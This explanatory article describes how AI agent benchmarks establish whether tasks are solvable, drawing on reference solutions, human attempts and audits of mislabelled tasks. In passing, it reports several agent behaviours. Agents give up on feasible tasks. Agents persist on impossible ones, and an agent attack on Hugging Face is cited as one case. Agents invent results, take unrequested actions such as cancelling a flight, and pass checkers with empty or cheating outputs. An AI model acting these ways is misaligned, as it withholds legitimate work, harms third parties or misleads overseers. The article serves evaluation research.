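# How evaluators establish whether an agent task is solvable or impossible

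## What does it mean to call an agent task feasible?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by running commands, clicking through web pages or calling software functions, then reading the results and choosing its next action. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. One well-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of reported software bugs, and an agent passes when its fix satisfies the project's tests. Researchers who score agents this way assume that every task has a solution. Other benchmarks deliberately include tasks assumed to have no solution, to test whether an agent will report the obstacle or press on.

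A task's feasibility label is the benchmark's recorded claim that the task is possible or impossible, and either claim can be wrong. Builders and auditors establish the label by storing a working solution, watching people attempt the task, asking experts to read it, or building in an obstacle that makes it impossible. Feasibility affects more than benchmark scores. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks among the contributing patterns.

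### The five parts of a task

An agent task has an instruction, an environment, tools, a budget and a checker. The instruction is the request in words. The environment is the system the agent works in, including its files, pages and records. The tools are what the agent can use to act, such as a browser, a command line or callable functions. The budget limits turns, time or money. The checker is the tests, script or judge that decides whether an attempt counts as a success.

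Published definitions tend to name only some of these. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a query, an environment and a set of tools. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines it as inputs plus success criteria, which covers the checker. Papers usually give the budget in an appendix. For example, *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) stops each single-agent run after 10 to 15 turns, depending on the benchmark. Hardly any runs reached the limit, so it made little difference, but a limit shorter than a task's shortest solution would make that task impossible.

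A task is feasible if at least one course of action open to the agent carries out the instruction in the task's environment, within the budget, and passes the checker. Otherwise, it is infeasible.

An invented example shows how feasibility depends on each part of a task. The instruction is "Book a double room for Ana Ruiz for 12 March through the hotel's website." The environment is a copy of that website, which lists rooms and prices but has no booking function. Its contact page gives an e-mail address, and a simulated front desk enters e-mailed requests in the reservations database. The agent has an e-mail client and a browser that reaches only this site, and it may take 30 actions. The checker is a script that searches the database for a reservation in the right name on the right date. As it stands, the task is infeasible because the instruction requires a booking route that does not exist.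 Changing one part can make the task feasible, and another single change can make it infeasible again.

| Starting point | Part changed | Change | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | Environment | The website gains a working booking form | Feasible |
| Original task | Instruction | Delete "through the hotel's website", so that e-mail is allowed | Feasible |
| E-mail allowed | Tools | Remove the e-mail client | Infeasible |
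| E-mail allowed | Budget | Cut 30 actions to 3, when booking by e-mail takes at least 8 | Infeasible |
| E-mail allowed | Checker | Count only reservations that came through a web form | Infeasible |

OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work, includes a task about the battery percentage. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that the virtual machine OSWorld's makers released reports no battery. The same instruction would be easy to carry out on a laptop.

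The five-part definition includes the checker and the budget, whereas Chen and colleagues ask whether the requirements and the available environment support what they call a warranted completion. If a faulty checker rejects every correct answer, the task may be feasible under their definition but is infeasible under the five-part one. Their definition suits judging whether the agent behaved sensibly, because the agent normally cannot see the checker. The five-part definition is safer for interpreting a score, because the agent could not have passed, whatever the cause.

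Neither version makes feasibility depend on how good the agent is. Chen and colleagues define feasibility as a function of the task alone, and success as a function of the task, the model and the harness, the software that feeds the model its prompts and carries out its actions. The separation is not perfectly clean in practice, because the harness often supplies some of the tools. A feasibility label that holds for an agent with a command line may not hold for one that can only click on a screen, so evaluators need to record the tool set with each label.

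### Four things that a recorded failure can mean

Most benchmarks record only a pass or a fail. A fail may mean the task was feasible but hard and the agent fell short. In one run on WorkArena, a benchmark of office work in the ServiceNow software, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Dong and colleagues attributed the failure to the agent.

An agent may also fail because the task was infeasible, with something it needed missing. That can be a tool, as when Cheng and colleagues remove the payment function from a task that requires a payment. The cause can also be a fact about the environment, as in one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a request to recover eleven records when only five ever existed.

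A task is underspecified when its instruction omits something the checker requires. Anthropic gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in which a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests check for it at one particular path. An agent that happens to pick that path passes, so the task is not strictly infeasible, but an agent that picks another fails through no fault of its own. Chen and colleagues do count underspecified tasks as infeasible, because they hold that the right response is to stop and point out the gap. Keeping the two categories separate is more useful for anyone checking labels, because a lucky guess can succeed on an underspecified task and the fix is to rewrite the instruction.

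Finally, the checker may have rejected correct work. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites, an agent correctly listed the five requested posts but was marked as failing. Anthropic describes its model Opus 4.5 failing a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service, after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. A task is infeasible for this reason only if its checker rejects every good solution.

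Dong and colleagues reviewed the full records of 150 runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had scored as failures, using two language models and two groups of human reviewers as judges. They attributed 122 of the failures to the agent. In 16 runs the agent had done the task and the checker was wrong, 7 failures came from broken tasks, and 5 remained unclear. Counting the checker errors and broken tasks together, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 22%. A task is broken if a faulty instruction, environment or checker makes its result unreliable as evidence about the agent. Such a task may be impossible or far too easy to pass, but the audit could find only impossible ones because it sampled only recorded failures. It also had no category for underspecified tasks, so it would probably have counted a script saved at an unexpected path as a checker error.

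An agent can detect only some of these conditions. Missing prerequisites are the most visible, though often not at the start. Chen and colleagues sort their blocked tasks by whether the evidence appears in the instruction, in the initial state of the environment, or only during execution, as when the agent looks up an order and finds that it belongs to another customer. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks, each with one doable version and one that contains a single obstacle. The agent can detect the obstacle from the query or the list of tools alone in 166 pairs (63%), but has to use its tools to discover it in the other 97.

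An agent can detect underspecification when the gap shows in the task text, for instance when two mandatory requirements conflict. It can't detect the missing file path this way, because "Write a script" looks like a complete instruction and the omission shows only by comparison with tests the agent does not see. If the checker runs after the agent has finished, the agent can't see a wrongful rejection at all. When a task is hard but feasible, a string of failed attempts looks to the agent much like an obstacle that nobody can remove, so a cautious agent may give up on work it could have done.

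### Over-declaration and under-declaration

An agent can wrongly declare a task infeasible, or fail to say so when a task is infeasible.

| | Agent declares the task infeasible | Agent does not declare it infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| **Label: feasible** | Over-declaration | Right decision, though the attempt may still fail |
| **Label: infeasible** | Right decision | Under-declaration |

The over-declaration rate is the share of feasible tasks that the agent declares infeasible (the upper left cell divided by the upper row's total). The under-declaration rate is the share of infeasible tasks that the agent does not declare infeasible (the lower right cell divided by the lower row's total). Cheng and colleagues call the under-declaration rate the false continue rate, and measured averages from 23.5% to 73.9% across nine models working as single agents. The table's rows are based on labels,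 which are all an evaluator has to go on, so wrong labels distort both rates.

An evaluator needs both rates because an agent can get an over-declaration rate of zero by never declaring a task infeasible, or an under-declaration rate of zero by always doing so. Liu and colleagues therefore give credit only when an agent handles both versions of a pair correctly. An agent that ignores the content and declares each task infeasible with probability *p* gets the feasible version right with probability 1 − *p* and the infeasible version right with probability *p*. It gets credit for the pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one quarter.

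The trade-off also appears in practice. Chen and colleagues ran two automatic searches for better harnesses, one rewarding only correct declarations on blocked tasks and the other also rewarding solved feasible tasks. On 45 feasible Terminal-Bench tasks outside the search, agents wrongly gave up on 4.4% with the harness from the first search and 0.7% with the harness from the second. These rates amount to about two tasks per run and one task in three runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is as expected.

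The rule for what counts as declaring a task infeasible matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues require an explicit refusal or a request for clarification. Halting silently does not qualify, nor does cancelling a customer's flight and then explaining that the rebooking was impossible. Chen and colleagues tested a baseline agent on 64 blocked tasks. It identified the true obstacle in 54, but it also avoided inventing a result and formally abandoned the task for the right reason in only 26. Its under-declaration rate is therefore about 16% if recognising the obstacle is enough and about 59% if the full response is necessary. Published rates are hard to compare unless the evaluators used the same rule.

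### Why one success outweighs many failures

An agent task is feasible if at least one permitted course of action succeeds, so a single successful example is enough to prove feasibility. Proving a task infeasible means showing that every permitted course of action fails, and no number of failed examples can do that.

The example counts only if the agent stayed within the five parts of the task and passed because it did what the instruction asked. In the original hotel task, an agent that ignores "through the hotel's website" and books by e-mail will pass the checker, but its pass does not show that the task as written was feasible. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Some customers in these tasks ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable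 ticket, and an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks. A success also shows only that the task was feasible in the environment as it was at the time. Of the 23 failures that Dong and colleagues audited on AssistantBench, whose tasks use the live web, five came from obstacles such as dead search engines and CAPTCHA walls.

Failures are weaker evidence than successes. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p* per independent attempt, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A hundred straight failures are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a *p* of almost 3%. That bound applies only to the agent tested, and a better one may succeed on its first try. Anthropic advises engineers that a 0% pass rate over many trials with a frontier model is most often a sign of a broken task. This is sensible advice about where to look, but Anthropic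 offers it as experience and gives no figures. Zhu and colleagues say more cautiously that consistent failure on easy tasks "may indicate" that the tasks are impossible.

A finite budget does not help much by itself, because 20 possible actions at each of 30 steps give about 10³⁹ sequences to try. Proving infeasibility takes an argument that covers all the sequences at once, which requires a limit on what the available actions can do. In the hotel task without the e-mail client, the agent can only read pages and follow links, and nothing on the site writes to the reservations database, so no sequence of clicks will produce a booking. If the agent also has a command line and open internet access, this argument fails because nobody can list everything the agent might do.

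Cheng and colleagues openly accept this restriction. They make tasks infeasible by removing tools, and they use only benchmarks with a fixed, fully listed set of tools, since an agent that could find others might still complete the task. Even then, the evaluator must show that none of the remaining tools can replace the missing one. In one of their tasks, the pipeline had removed a dictionary but left an encyclopedia and a search engine available. Infeasibility is easier to show when the obstacle is a fixed fact about the environment. If only five genuine records ever existed, no command will recover eleven, so the evaluator doesn't need to list the commands but must know for certain how many records there were.

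The same asymmetry makes one kind of labeling error easier to find than the other. One legitimate success shows that a task was wrongly labeled infeasible. If a task is wrongly labeled feasible, every agent fails it, just as they would a very hard task, so the error can stay in a benchmark for years unless someone examines the task itself.

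## What does a working reference solution prove?

One success proves a task feasible, and the easiest way to get one is to build the task from work somebody has already finished. The builder stores that work as a reference solution, runs the checker on it, and labels the task feasible if it passes. SWE-bench, the source of SWE-bench Verified, works this way, as do several later coding benchmarks.

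### How a closed bug report becomes a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from GitHub, a site where developers host code. Users report bugs or request features by opening issues, and developers propose changes to the code by submitting pull requests, which a project's maintainers can merge. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept as candidates the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files.

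They then split each pull request into the parts of a task. The issue text became the instruction, and the code as it stood before the pull request became the environment. Changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path became the checker, and all other changes became the reference solution, which coding benchmarks call the gold patch. The agent gets the issue and the old code but never sees the tests or the fix.

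To validate a candidate, Jimenez and colleagues installed the old code, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the reference solution and ran the same tests again. Fail-to-pass tests fail in the first run and pass in the second, and are supposed to capture the bug. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times, and catch a patch that fixes the bug but breaks something else. They dropped a candidate if it had no fail-to-pass tests or if the installation or either run crashed. About one in five candidates survived, giving 2,294 tasks. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and an agent succeeds only if its patch passes all of them.

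Some tests pass before the reference fix and fail after it. SWE-bench leaves these tests out of the scoring, which is fair to the agent because the reference solution fails them too. But a fix that breaks a working feature is a poor model of a correct answer. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a version for several programming languages, runs the project's full test suite on the old code, then with the new tests, then with the new tests and the fix. It discards any pull request whose fix makes a passing test fail.

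### The two basic checks

Running the tests before and after the fix checks that doing nothing fails and that the reference solution passes. If the reference solution fails, the environment, the checker or the solution itself is faulty, and the builder has no proof that the task is feasible. If doing nothing passes, the checker gives credit for no work, as it did on the τ-bench airline tasks that an agent could pass with empty responses.

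The unfixed code can also fail the tests for the wrong reason. Suppose the fix adds a new function and the new tests call it by name. The tests crash on the old code because the function does not exist, and they pass on the fixed code, so the candidate task looks fine. But an agent that repairs the bug with a function of another name will fail. Jimenez and colleagues removed candidates whose tests showed errors from missing names on the old code, reasoning that developers choose names arbitrarily and even a human might find them impossible to guess.

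*SWE-Factory* (2025), which presents an automatic pipeline for building such tasks, reports the same problem and calls it "error2pass". Its case study found that including tasks with this problem makes models look less capable than they are. Compared with manual annotation, the pipeline's automatic before-and-after check had a precision of 0.92, so about one in twelve of the tasks it accepted did not meet the human standard.

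### A solution that passes and an instruction that does not lead to it

The task scikit-learn-14520 passes both checks but is still nearly hopeless. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes the issue and the test in full. In scikit-learn, a machine learning library, a class that turns documents into numerical vectors has a method that accepts an argument called `copy`. A user noticed that the library ignores the caller's value for `copy` because the code sets its own, and asked whether they were missing something. The agent gets only this issue, without being told whether the behaviour is a bug, or whether the maintainers would rather make the argument work or remove it.

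The maintainers decided to remove the `copy` argument. The fail-to-pass test calls the method with `copy=True` and checks for a deprecation warning, a message telling programmers to stop using a feature. The warning must match the maintainers' wording, including the versions in which they deprecated the argument (0.22) and planned to remove it (0.24). They settled that wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent cannot read.

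The test fails on the old code, which gives no warning, and passes with the reference solution, which gives one. Jimenez and colleagues' filter for missing names catches nothing, because the test runs normally.

An agent might read the issue as a bug report and make `copy` work, which is a reasonable repair but fails. A more perceptive agent might guess that the maintainers want to retire the argument, and so write a clear warning in its own words, but that also fails. OpenAI calls the task "nearly impossible".

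The task is underspecified rather than strictly infeasible, like the Terminal-Bench task whose instruction omits the script's path. A model could even reproduce the exact warning from memory, because the later scikit-learn code is public and OpenAI thinks models have likely seen such material in training. Passing this way would not show that the issue contains enough information to solve the task.

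A reference solution proves that the checker accepts some answer, but not that the instruction leads to that answer. The two basic checks can't show this either, because the fix and the test come from the same pull request and were bound to agree. The test also has to be compared with the issue, which running the code does not do. OpenAI therefore had software developers read the tasks, which produced SWE-bench Verified.

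The instruction is only one of the parts that a stored solution leaves untested.

| Part of the task | What a passing reference solution shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Nothing, because nobody has to read it to run the solution | Whether it includes everything the checker requires |
| Environment | The necessary files and packages were present in that run | Whether they are present on another machine or at a later date |
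| Tools | The environment can reach an accepted state | Whether the agent's own tools can bring it there |
| Budget | Applying a finished answer fits within the limit | Whether there is time to find the answer |
| Checker | It accepts at least one result | Whether it accepts other correct results |

### Why the solution must run again on every new machine

Jimenez and colleagues saved the test results from their validation runs so that later users would not have to run the reference solutions again. This saves computing time, but if a user's installation differs in some package, a test may fail there whatever the agent writes, and the user cannot tell this from the saved results. OpenAI listed this among the main faults of the original benchmark, because environments were hard to set up reliably and tests sometimes failed for valid patches.

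*SWT-Bench* (2024), which reuses the same tasks to study how well agents write tests, reports that the reference solutions for 311 of the 2,294 tasks (13.6%) either produced errors or did not reliably pass their own tests. Those solutions therefore failed to show that the tasks were solvable in the SWT-Bench setup. The tasks may still be solvable, because the failures include unstable tests and faults that another installation might not have.

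OpenAI and the SWE-bench team then moved the benchmark into containers, which bundle code with the software it depends on. This helped, but the research organisation Epoch AI still evaluates models on only 484 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its infrastructure (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). Typical causes are tests that need network access and code that is incompatible with the package versions specified for it. Epoch blocks the network so that models cannot look up the human fixes, which is sensible but makes any task whose tests need the network infeasible.

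Other evaluators have excluded different tasks. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Anthropic later fixed the failures and ran all 500. Agents had solved 11 of the 16 tasks that Epoch leaves out at least once in runs for one of the SWE-bench developers' leaderboards. The instructions and code were the same in both cases, and only the setup differed.

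The 16 tasks have little effect on an ordinary success rate. Epoch reports that GPT-5 Mini's score on that leaderboard would be 59.8% without them, against 59.9% with them. They could have a larger effect on how often agents are recorded as giving up. If Epoch had kept them, up to 3.2% of its feasible labels would have been wrong, and an agent that noticed an incompatible package and reported it would have counted as giving up on a task it could do.

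Self-hosted websites have the same weakness. In *WEB$HELL*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) could run only 789 of the 812 tasks in WebArena-Verified, a 2025 edition of WebArena, because they could not download the Wikipedia corpus that the other 23 need. The instructions and checkers for those 23 tasks had not changed.

One pass in the right environment is not quite enough either, because some solutions pass only some of the time. If a reference solution passes 90% of its runs, a single run has only a 10% chance of exposing the problem. Ten independent runs have about a 65% chance of including at least one failure.

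### Live websites

Re-running a stored solution assumes that the evaluator controls the environment, but evaluators don't control live websites. WebVoyager consists of 643 tasks on 15 real websites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, had two annotators independently examine every task. More than 75 contain fixed dates, many of which have passed. One task, to find a hotel in Bali for 1 to 4 January 2024, was feasible when it was written but became infeasible once the dates passed. Other tasks became impossible when a site changed or dropped a feature.

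Whether a task on a live site is feasible can also depend on where the agent is. ESPN shows or hides sports such as ice hockey based on the visitor's location. Some sites intermittently show a CAPTCHA, and evaluators disagree about whether to count the resulting failure against the agent.

Since nobody maintains WebVoyager, each evaluator has decided which tasks to drop. Akkil and colleagues found that the developers of the agent Browser Use had removed 55 tasks as "impossible", while Skyvern's developers removed 8 and Convergence's removed 3. OpenAI and Google DeepMind removed some without giving a number. Akkil and colleagues judged many of the 55 to be difficult rather than impossible, but they don't say how many. Most of these researchers work at Emergence AI, which built a competing agent, so an independent count would help.

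Browser Use reported an 89% success rate on the remaining 588 tasks. If its agent would have failed the other 55, the rate on the full set would have been about 81%. An evaluator who treats repeated failure as proof of impossibility can unintentionally remove the hardest tasks and raise the score. Kim and colleagues used a safer rule on WebWalkerQA, a set of questions about live websites. They dropped a question only if its reference page was inaccessible or no longer contained the evidence for the answer. This rule doesn't depend on how any agent performed.

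Akkil and colleagues repaired tasks by replacing fixed dates with relative ones, such as 20 days from now, which a script fills in just before each run. They also argue that when a task becomes unachievable, its maintainers should formally remove it and recalculate every earlier score, so that old and new results cover the same tasks.

### How Terminal-Bench accepts a task

Terminal-Bench's maintainers use additional checks to try to cover what a reference solution does not prove. The task format is described in *task difference*, a documentation page for Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark. Each task comes with a script containing the reference solution, which a program called the Oracle agent copies into the task's container and runs. This is slightly stronger evidence than applying a finished patch, because the script has to reach the accepted state by running commands in the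 container, much as a real agent would.

Justin Bauer, a Terminal-Bench contributor and task reviewer, describes the benchmark's acceptance process in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026). Whenever anyone changes a task, an automatic system checks that the reference solution scores 1.0 and that doing nothing scores 0.0. An automated reviewer then applies 35 criteria. One, which scikit-learn-14520 would have failed, is whether a reader could derive the tests from the instruction alone.

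Next, leading AI agents attempt the task, and reviewers read the records to see whether failures come from lack of ability, unclear instructions or a broken environment. Other agents are told to cheat, which shows whether the checker can be fooled. According to Terminal-Bench's announcement of version 3.0, domain experts also compare the instruction with the checker. Bercovich's *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task* recommends tests that check outcomes and accept alternative correct solutions, and advises task authors to run the reference solution themselves and study failed attempts.

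Bauer later checked whether the hardest tasks in the released set could be solved at all. Most could, but a small number (he gives no figure) could not, even though they had passed all the earlier checks. Some had instructions that conflicted with the checker, and others had time limits too short for the work that the reference solution took for granted. A script that already contains the answer spends no time looking for it, so running it is weak evidence that the time limit is long enough.

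Bauer also ran reference solutions and checkers in parallel and back to back, which exposed failures that a single clean run had missed. His employer, Snorkel AI, sells such datasets and so has an interest in promoting continuous checking, but he is reporting faults in a benchmark he helped build.

Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, addressed several of these problems. After trial runs with generous resources, its maintainers gave every task an eight-hour limit, and they report that leading models now rarely or never run out of time. They fixed 19 tasks with unstable results or faulty specifications and removed 8, two of them for quality or compatibility problems they could not resolve.

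The maintainers also use new version numbers to show users what to do with old results. If the maintainers change an instruction, the agent's environment, its tools or its resources, users must run the agents again. If they change only the checker, users can regrade the saved work. If they only repair an unstable reference solution, the old scores remain valid, since the agents never depended on it.

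## What do human attempts prove?

Unlike a stored solution, a human attempt tests whether someone given only the instruction can understand it, find an answer and finish within a limit. If that person passes the checker, the instruction contained enough information and the environment allowed the task to be completed.

METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, comes close to this ideal. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes its paid "baseliners", professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They work in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions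 and means of acting as the agents.

METR also had people complete every task in its original suite at least once, to confirm that the instructions were sufficient. Many of these people were its own staff or worked under different conditions, so METR left their attempts out of its time measurements. Their successes are still evidence that the tasks are feasible, but measuring a typical time requires comparable people working under fixed conditions.

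### Differences that weaken a human success

A person's success may depend on tools or information that the agent lacks. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks, the people who set METR's human baseline could use AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised their scores. METR set the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. At least one of them must have scored at or above that average, so the mark is attainable, though perhaps only with AI tools. People doing OSWorld tasks look at the screen, but some of the agents that *OSWorld* (2024) tested received only a text description of it. A person's success at editing a photograph therefore does not show that such an agent could do it.

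People and agents may also have different budgets. OSWorld originally stopped agents after 15 steps, which its developers considered enough for most tasks, and so presumably not for all. People had no such limit, and a significant number of tasks took them 900 seconds or more. Human times also can't be reliably converted into steps. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark covering five operating systems, reports that people averaged 89 steps and 165 seconds per task on macOS, the most steps and the least time of any system. On Android they averaged 46 steps but took 207 seconds.

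Prior knowledge can matter even more. Kwa and colleagues gave outside baseliners some real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and compared them with the repository's maintainers, who were 5 to 18 times faster. One issue stated only that a statistical procedure did not reweight runs. A maintainer resolved it in 20 minutes with full marks, while a baseliner spent 113 minutes and scored 0.25 out of 1, meaning that the code needed changes before it could be merged. The maintainer's success shows that someone who knew the project could make the repair, but it is much weaker evidence that the issue tells a newcomer enough to do so.

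Finally, the person has to pass the same checker as the agent. In that comparison, maintainers graded the work by hand, as they would review any proposed change. A developer who attempted scikit-learn-14520 and wrote a sensible deprecation warning in their own words might well satisfy a maintainer but would fail the benchmark's test.

### What repeated failures show

Human failures do count for something, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose that a share *q* of the tasks is infeasible and that a person succeeds on a feasible task with probability *p*. Everybody fails an infeasible task. As with repeated runs of one agent, *n* independent attempts at a feasible task all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tasks that *n* people have tried and failed therefore include all the infeasible ones, a share *q* of the whole, and some feasible ones, a share (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability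 that such a task is infeasible is

P(infeasible) = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

| Share infeasible (*q*) | Success on feasible tasks (*p*) | After 1 failure | After 2 failures | After 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 34% | 70% | 91% |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 14% | 18% | 24% |
| 0.02 | 0.78 | 8% | 30% | 66% |

Each failure multiplies the odds of infeasibility by 1/(1 − *p*), which is about 4.5 when *p* is 0.78 and 1.4 when *p* is 0.3. Thirteen failures by the weaker solvers therefore raise the odds about as much as three by the stronger ones. Three failures are much less conclusive when few tasks were infeasible to begin with, as the third row shows.

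The value 0.78 comes from *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), in which five computer science graduate students attempted one task from each of 170 templates and completed 133 (78.24%). The students had largely the same guidelines as the agents, including the advice that some tasks might be impossible. They succeeded on 77.30% of the tasks labelled achievable and on all of those labelled unachievable, though judging by the percentages, only seven tasks were labelled unachievable.

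The students' failures don't show that many WebArena tasks cannot be performed, although *WebATLAS* (2025), which presents a web agent, cites the 78% figure as evidence of this. Zhou and colleagues examined the recordings and found that half of the failures came from misread requests (such as giving the travel distance instead of the travel time), incomplete answers or unfinished work. In the other half, the students went off target altogether. Some of those tasks may be infeasible, but one failure by one student is poor evidence of that.

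The value of *p* also depends on who attempts the tasks and which tasks they get. OSWorld's own student testers solved 88% of the 100 WebArena tasks they were given. With that value of *p*, a single failure would imply a 48% chance of infeasibility instead of 34%. Evaluators also can't observe *p* directly, because the measured rate covers all the tasks labelled feasible, including any with a wrong label. If 10% of the WebArena tasks labelled achievable were in fact infeasible, a measured rate of 77.3% would mean that students solved about 86% of the truly feasible ones, and a single failure would imply a 44% chance of infeasibility.

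### Why people fail the same tasks

The formula assumes the failures are independent, but feasible tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose 80% of the feasible tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.95, and the other 20% are hard, with a success rate of 0.10, so the average is still 0.78. With *q* at 0.1, the chance that the task is infeasible is still 34% after one failure. It rises to only 40% after the second and 43% after the third, while the formula gives 70% and 91%. After the first failure the task is probably either infeasible or hard, and the next person is likely to fail in either case.

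People with similar training probably find the same tasks hard. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), at least three graduates in computing or closely related fields timed themselves on each search or coding task. Their times had a correlation of 0.83, so a task that was slow for one graduate was usually slow for the others, though this measures speed rather than failure.

Several people may also fail the same solvable task because they all give up too early, so their agreement doesn't prove that the task is impossible. *VisualWebArena* (2024), a benchmark of web tasks that require understanding images, reports that seven college students completed 88.7% of 230 tasks. Many of the failures were on tasks that required exhaustive search, such as finding the post that contained a particular image. Students often searched for 5 to 10 minutes, gave up and assumed that the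 task was unachievable.

METR's payment scheme had a similar effect on all its baseliners at once. It rewarded success and speed, so a baseliner facing a difficult task could earn more by guessing quickly or by abandoning it for another. Kwa and colleagues also attribute failures to insufficient expertise, interruptions and boredom. They report 286 successes on the longer tasks, out of about 460 attempts by one count and 558 by another that includes RE-Bench. Success rates on the longest tasks were often below 50%, so the formula would require many failures even if they were independent.

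A second solver with a different background is therefore more useful than another with the same background. For example, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people attempted the private evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They scored 97% and 98%, but together they solved every task.

Larger groups also leave fewer tasks unsolved. In *H-ARC* (2024), ten people recruited online attempted each public ARC-AGI-1 task, with three tries each. At least one person solved 98.8% of the tasks, and at least three people solved over 90%. About ten of the 800 public tasks remained unsolved, and the researchers expected more people or more tries to reduce that number.

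OSWorld shows how much the choice of solver can matter. Its testers, computer science students who had never used the software, completed 72.36% of the 369 tasks and failed 102. But two authors who had not written a given task had already attempted it during quality control and helped revise it. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) later provided a manually written and cross-checked sequence of optimal actions for every task. For the 30 labelled infeasible, the sequence presumably ends with the agent declaring failure. Most of the 102 failures therefore probably happened because the testers did not know the software. The human rate is not a ceiling for agents either, since *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that frontier agents score above 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a later edition.

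OSWorld's labels depend heavily on these human checks. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that the benchmark has no automated way to systematically verify whether its tasks are feasible.

### What happens when builders keep only the tasks that people solved

Some benchmark builders discard every task that too few people solved, so they don't have to interpret the failures. ARC-AGI-2 is the best documented case. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate tasks on 407 members of the public in 90-minute sessions, paying each person $115 to $150 plus $5 for every task solved. Participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, about seven per grid, and 62% of the attempts succeeded.

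An ARC-AGI-2 task advanced only if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within their first two tries. This rule was slightly lenient, because about a third of the candidate tasks had several test grids and a task could advance without anybody solving all of them. Two outside testers then completed every task in the evaluation sets. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the next benchmark in the series, describes ARC-AGI-2 as calibrated with over 400 people, but only two to ten people tried each final task.

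Every task in the final evaluation sets is human-solvable because the builders removed the ones that failed this test. Individual people still failed often, with an average success rate of 75% per task.

Requiring at least two successes also discards feasible tasks, mostly hard ones. If seven people independently attempt a task with one test grid and each has a 0.62 probability of success, the chance that fewer than two succeed is about 1%. That chance rises to 33% at a probability of 0.3 and 85% at 0.1, so the rule would usually discard a task that one person in ten can solve.

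Stricter rules about how many people must solve a task remove more tasks. A rule requiring three solvers would have discarded up to 9% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks in the H-ARC tests, even though at least one person had solved each of them. In its set of very short software tasks, METR dropped any that more than one baseliner failed, which reduced the set from 71 tasks to 66.

This makes sense for ARC-AGI-2, whose builders wanted puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. It is less suitable for measuring how often agents declare a feasible task infeasible, because a cautious agent would be most likely to make that mistake on the missing tasks. An over-declaration rate measured on the remaining tasks would probably be too low.

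Time measurements can have the same selection bias. METR rates a task's length by the geometric mean of its successful human times. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out failures biases the ratings downwards, especially on long tasks, because the average tends to exclude people who would have needed more time.

### Timed attempts and estimated times

A successful timed attempt shows that a task can be done and how long it took that person. An estimate is someone's opinion of how long the task would take, and that person usually assumes it can be done. Benchmarks often publish both kinds of number as "human time".

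METR has kept long tasks that lack a successful baseline, which avoids some of the selection caused by dropping them but means relying on estimates. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest from expert judgement or the time people took during quality tests. An estimate alone does not show that anyone has completed the task, though someone may well have.

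In the same update METR removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to pass by cheating, or the scoring had errors. People had completed every task in the original suite at least once, so one success does not expose every fault. The person may have guessed what a confusing description meant, and good work will still pass a checker that wrongly accepts bad work.

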